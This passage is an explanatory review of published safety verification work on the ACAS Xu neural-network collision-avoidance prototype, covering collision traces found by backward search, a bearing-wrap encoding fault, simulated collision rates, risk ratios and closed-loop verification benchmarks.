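This result needs to be rerun, though, because Bak and Tran list the sixth value of τ as 50 seconds, while other descriptions of the networks give 40. The trace changes networks at the points that fit 50. With 40, ten of its steps would use a different network. Those networks might also advise weak right, but one different advisory that early could move the ownship by hundreds of feet, and the final distance is only 1.5 feet inside the limit. The other three collisions use only the networks for τ = 0, so the discrepancy doesn't affect them.

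**Bearing wrap.** The ownship turns gently left for 86 seconds while a faster intruder moves round behind it. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, the bearing θ changes from −179.29 to 179.39 degrees. The real change is only 1.32 degrees, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. At that step the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and 16 seconds later the aircraft are 471 feet apart. If the ownship had continued its weak left turn, the closest distance would have been about 700 feet.

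Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the collision. A network that receives an angle as an ordinary number doesn't automatically treat −π and π as the same direction. It has to learn this in training, and may learn it imperfectly. The HorizontalCAS networks avoid this problem for the intruder's position by taking it as x and y coordinates.

The switch may have another explanation, because the intruder really does move from one side of the ownship to the other at that step, and a table might switch turns there too. The other three traces cross the same point without any change of advisory, so the jump in θ doesn't always cause a switch. Anyone can test the encoding without the table by running N(2,1) twice on the state at the switch, once with θ = −π and once with θ = π. These inputs describe the same encounter, so any difference in the scores is an error in the network.

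### Whether compression made the system unsafe

The title of Bak and Tran's paper calls the neural network compression unsafe. The collisions show that the compressed system is unsafe, even in ideal conditions. But the researchers never ran the original table through the same encounters, so the collisions can't establish that compression made the system unsafe.

Of the four, the bearing wrap gives the best reason to suspect the networks, because the jump comes from how they represent an angle. In the edge-of-range encounter, the range limit and the preference for weak turns could both come directly from the table. The two collisions that the networks created could come from either the table or the networks.

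Two tests with the prototype table would distinguish between these explanations. The first would look up every state in a trace to find where the network's advisory first differs from the table's. The second would rerun the encounter from the same starting state, using the table's advisories, to see whether the aircraft avoids the collision. The second test matters even if the advisories differ, since the table's turns might also lead to a collision. A fair comparison would also need a backward search on the table, because its advisories could lead to collisions in encounters where the networks are safe.

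### How often the networks cause collisions

To see whether ordinary simulation would have revealed these problems, Bak and Tran simulated random encounters under the same ideal conditions. They drew angles and speeds uniformly from the networks' full range and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each type of flight.

| Type of flight | Average collisions per 1.5 million encounters | Approximate rate |
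| --- | --- | --- |
| Same altitude | 17.07 | 1 in 88,000 |
| Converging altitudes | 0.07 | 1 in 21 million |

The second rate is based on about seven collisions in 150 million encounters, so it is very uncertain. It is much lower partly because the aircraft must also be close together when they lose vertical separation.

In the level-flight collisions, the ownship's speed averaged 133.4 feet per second (about 79 knots) and the intruder's averaged 997.8 (about 591 knots), although Bak and Tran describe these encounters as having a fast ownship and a slow intruder. The fastest ownship in any of these collisions flew at 452.3 feet per second. The backward search, however, found a level-flight collision with the ownship flying at 881.6 feet per second, which 150 million random flights had missed.

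Earlier simulations had put the risk at about 1 in 10,000, roughly ten times the level-flight rate. The two figures are compatible because the earlier encounters concentrated on near misses and included sensor noise and changes of speed and course. The table had a similar risk in those simulations. Bak and Tran point out that the earlier figure couldn't show whether a collision came from the noise or from the system's own decisions, whereas theirs rules out noise as the cause.

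### Lower average risk, new collisions

Aviation authorities judge these systems partly by their risk ratio. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe it as an internationally accepted safety measure. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.) It compares two probabilities over the same set of encounters:

risk ratio = chance of a near mid-air collision with the system / chance without it

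Suppose that 200 of 10,000 encounters would end in a near mid-air collision without a collision avoidance system. With the system, 190 of these end safely and 10 do not, but its turns cause near collisions in 6 encounters that would otherwise have been safe. The total is now 16, so the risk ratio is 16/200, or 0.08. This is a net reduction of 92%, but the ratio alone doesn't show that the system caused 6 of the 16 near collisions.

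The prototype networks seem to fit this pattern. Bak and Tran don't report how many of their random encounters would end within 500 feet if neither aircraft turned, but the number can be estimated from geometry. When the intruder's bearing is random, the share of encounters on such a course is arcsin(500 / ρ) / π, or about 0.26% at their starting distances. That is roughly 3,850 in 1.5 million, although checking once per second would catch somewhat fewer. The networks reduce the number to 17, a risk ratio of around half a percent. Some of those 17 may be collisions that the networks caused.

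The risk ratio also depends on the choice of encounters. Designers test these systems on encounter models, statistical descriptions of how aircraft behave near each other. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, recent models for ACAS X drew on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Such models preserve patterns like the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. They will rarely put an aircraft at 68 knots and another at 650 knots at the same altitude, so the turn back into the path would barely affect the risk ratio. This is reasonable for estimating overall risk, but a good ratio can't rule out a serious fault in an uncommon encounter.

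### Speeds at which no collisions were found

Since the first collisions involved slow ownships, Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ones. The rounded system had no collisions for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and every intruder speed in the networks' range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The rounded system failed at ownship speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, which led them to the fast-ownship collision.

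They also tested an ownship at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185, the speeds used in the HorizontalCAS proof. The rounded version of the prototype was safe at those speeds too. The original networks allow a collision when the ownship flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder at 1,100, so a proof for one pair of speeds does not show that the networks are safe at another.

The earlier *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) instead followed encounters forwards and checked every moment between advisories, so it couldn't miss two aircraft passing each other. It also allowed for a one-second delay before each advisory takes effect. The aircraft flew at the same altitude, at 700 and 600 feet per second, and the ownship first detected the intruder at 8,000 feet. After 12 days of computing, the researchers had proved the system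 safe for 90.3% of the possible starting states.

The other 9.7% are unproved but not necessarily unsafe. Clavière and colleagues didn't search them for actual collisions. The proof succeeded least often, about 75% of the time, when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right. They suggest using the results in flight by switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state.

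### Closed-loop benchmarks

Verification tools are compared mainly on single outputs, but researchers have also tried using them to check whole encounters. *Neural network verification methods for closed-loop ACAS Xu properties* (Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of closed-loop tests and analysed selected encounters with two tools, NNV and nnenum. These analyses start from small sets of states. Bak and Tran's search is much broader, but it relies on rounding the inputs, which becomes impractical for systems with many inputs.

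*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed eight benchmarks of increasing difficulty. The easiest vary a single quantity, such as the intruder's heading, and the hardest, T8, varies the starting position, both speeds and the heading. Sheikhi and Bak simulated a million random encounters for each. At equal altitude, the benchmarks produced between 4 and 5,963 collisions per million. Most of that spread comes from the values each benchmark holds fixed, so only T8's collision rate gives much information about the whole range of encounters.

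For T8, they also tested intruders that turn throughout the encounter:

| Intruder's movement | Collisions per million encounters at equal altitude |
| --- | --- |
| Straight | 8 |
| Constant weak left | 583 |
| Constant weak right | 599 |
| Constant strong left | 411 |
| Constant strong right | 450 |

The paper labels these rates both as percentages and as collisions per million. Only percentages make sense, because a million flights can't produce 0.0008 of a collision, so the table converts the rates from percentages. The figure for straight flight is close to Bak and Tran's, which works out at about 11 per million.

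Collisions are 50 to 75 times as common when the intruder turns. The networks have no input for its turn rate, so at any given moment they can't distinguish a turning intruder from one that will fly straight. The increase shows how much the original collision rate depends on the assumption of straight flight. Sheikhi and Bak don't report how often the same encounters would end in a collision without the networks, so we can't tell from these rates whether the networks make turning intruders more dangerous.

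Sheikhi and Bak thought that fully verifying T8 was beyond the tools of 2023. They also proposed harder versions with position errors of 100 feet, imperfect turn rates and delays of up to a quarter of a second, but their published results use none of these.

Little recent work flies the ACAS Xu networks through whole encounters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still tests the 45 networks on the ten properties from 2017, one output at a time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies a way to certify neural networks, but its examples are HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS.

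### Whether a property violation has led to a collision

None of these studies follows a counterexample to φ2, φ7 or φ8 through to a collision, and the four published collisions don't involve violations of those properties. φ7 and φ8 concern N(1,9) and N(2,9), which the collision traces never use. φ2 applies only when the intruder is slower than 60 feet per second, and the slowest intruder in the traces flies at 390.

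None of the ten properties covers any state in the four traces, so a set of networks could satisfy all ten and still lead to every one of these collisions.

Some evidence suggests that the violations of φ2 are harmless. The property applies only when the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and Bak and Tran's safe result covers those speeds. In the rounded system, therefore, an encounter that passes through φ2's region has no collision at any of the one-second checks. This supports Katz and colleagues' 2017 judgement that the violations are acceptable, though for a different reason from the one they gave. The result doesn't cover a turning intruder, more than one intruder, or original networks that behave differently from their rounded version.

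The evidence on φ8 is less reassuring. The safe result covers only ownship speeds of 1,000 feet per second or more, while φ8's region starts at 600. For six seconds of the fast-ownship encounter, the intruder is behind and to the right on a nearly parallel course, which is exactly the geometry φ8 describes. N(3,4) and N(3,3) then advise right turns, towards the intruder, which φ8 would forbid. These advisories don't violate φ8 as written, because they follow a weak right and come with at most 12 seconds left, but they show that this kind of advisory can end badly when little time remains. The φ8 violation itself occurs with about 100 seconds left, which gives later advisories much more time to correct it.

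Nobody has published a comparable test for φ7. N(1,9) gives a forbidden strong turn as its first advisory, at least a minute and a half before the aircraft reach the same altitude. The fast-ownship encounter shows that an unnecessary early turn can keep two aircraft close together until they reach the same altitude, but that turn was weak and came from a different network.

Anyone with the networks could test a particular counterexample in two steps. The first is to simulate the encounter forwards from that state, with the right previous advisory and τ, to see whether it ends in a collision. The second is to search backwards to see whether an encounter that starts outside the networks' range can reach that state. A counterexample that is reachable and leads to a collision would provide the missing evidence that the property violations can be dangerous in practice. Simulating the ownship flying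 straight from the same state would help show whether the networks' turns are responsible.

### The prototype and the system in use

In 2017, Gopinath and colleagues wrote that the US Federal Aviation Administration was exploring a version of ACAS Xu that used 45 networks. None of the later studies describes an in-service aircraft that uses these networks. In their 2025 overview, Katz, Moss and colleagues describe ACAS X as looking up its advisories in a numeric table and present neural network compression as a research topic.

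Unlike the prototype, the full ACAS Xu can advise a climb or descent as well as a turn, and uses a separate table to coordinate its turns with those of another equipped aircraft. In the three level-flight collisions, a change of altitude might have kept the aircraft apart.

It is harder to establish how widely ACAS Xu itself is used. European standards for it date from 2020, but a published standard doesn't mean aircraft carry the system. The 2025 overview lists the US equipment approvals for TCAS and for the ACAS X versions for large manned aircraft, but none for ACAS Xu.

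The published collisions therefore can't be read as a list of faults in current aircraft. A backward search on the standard tables would be a better test of the current logic.
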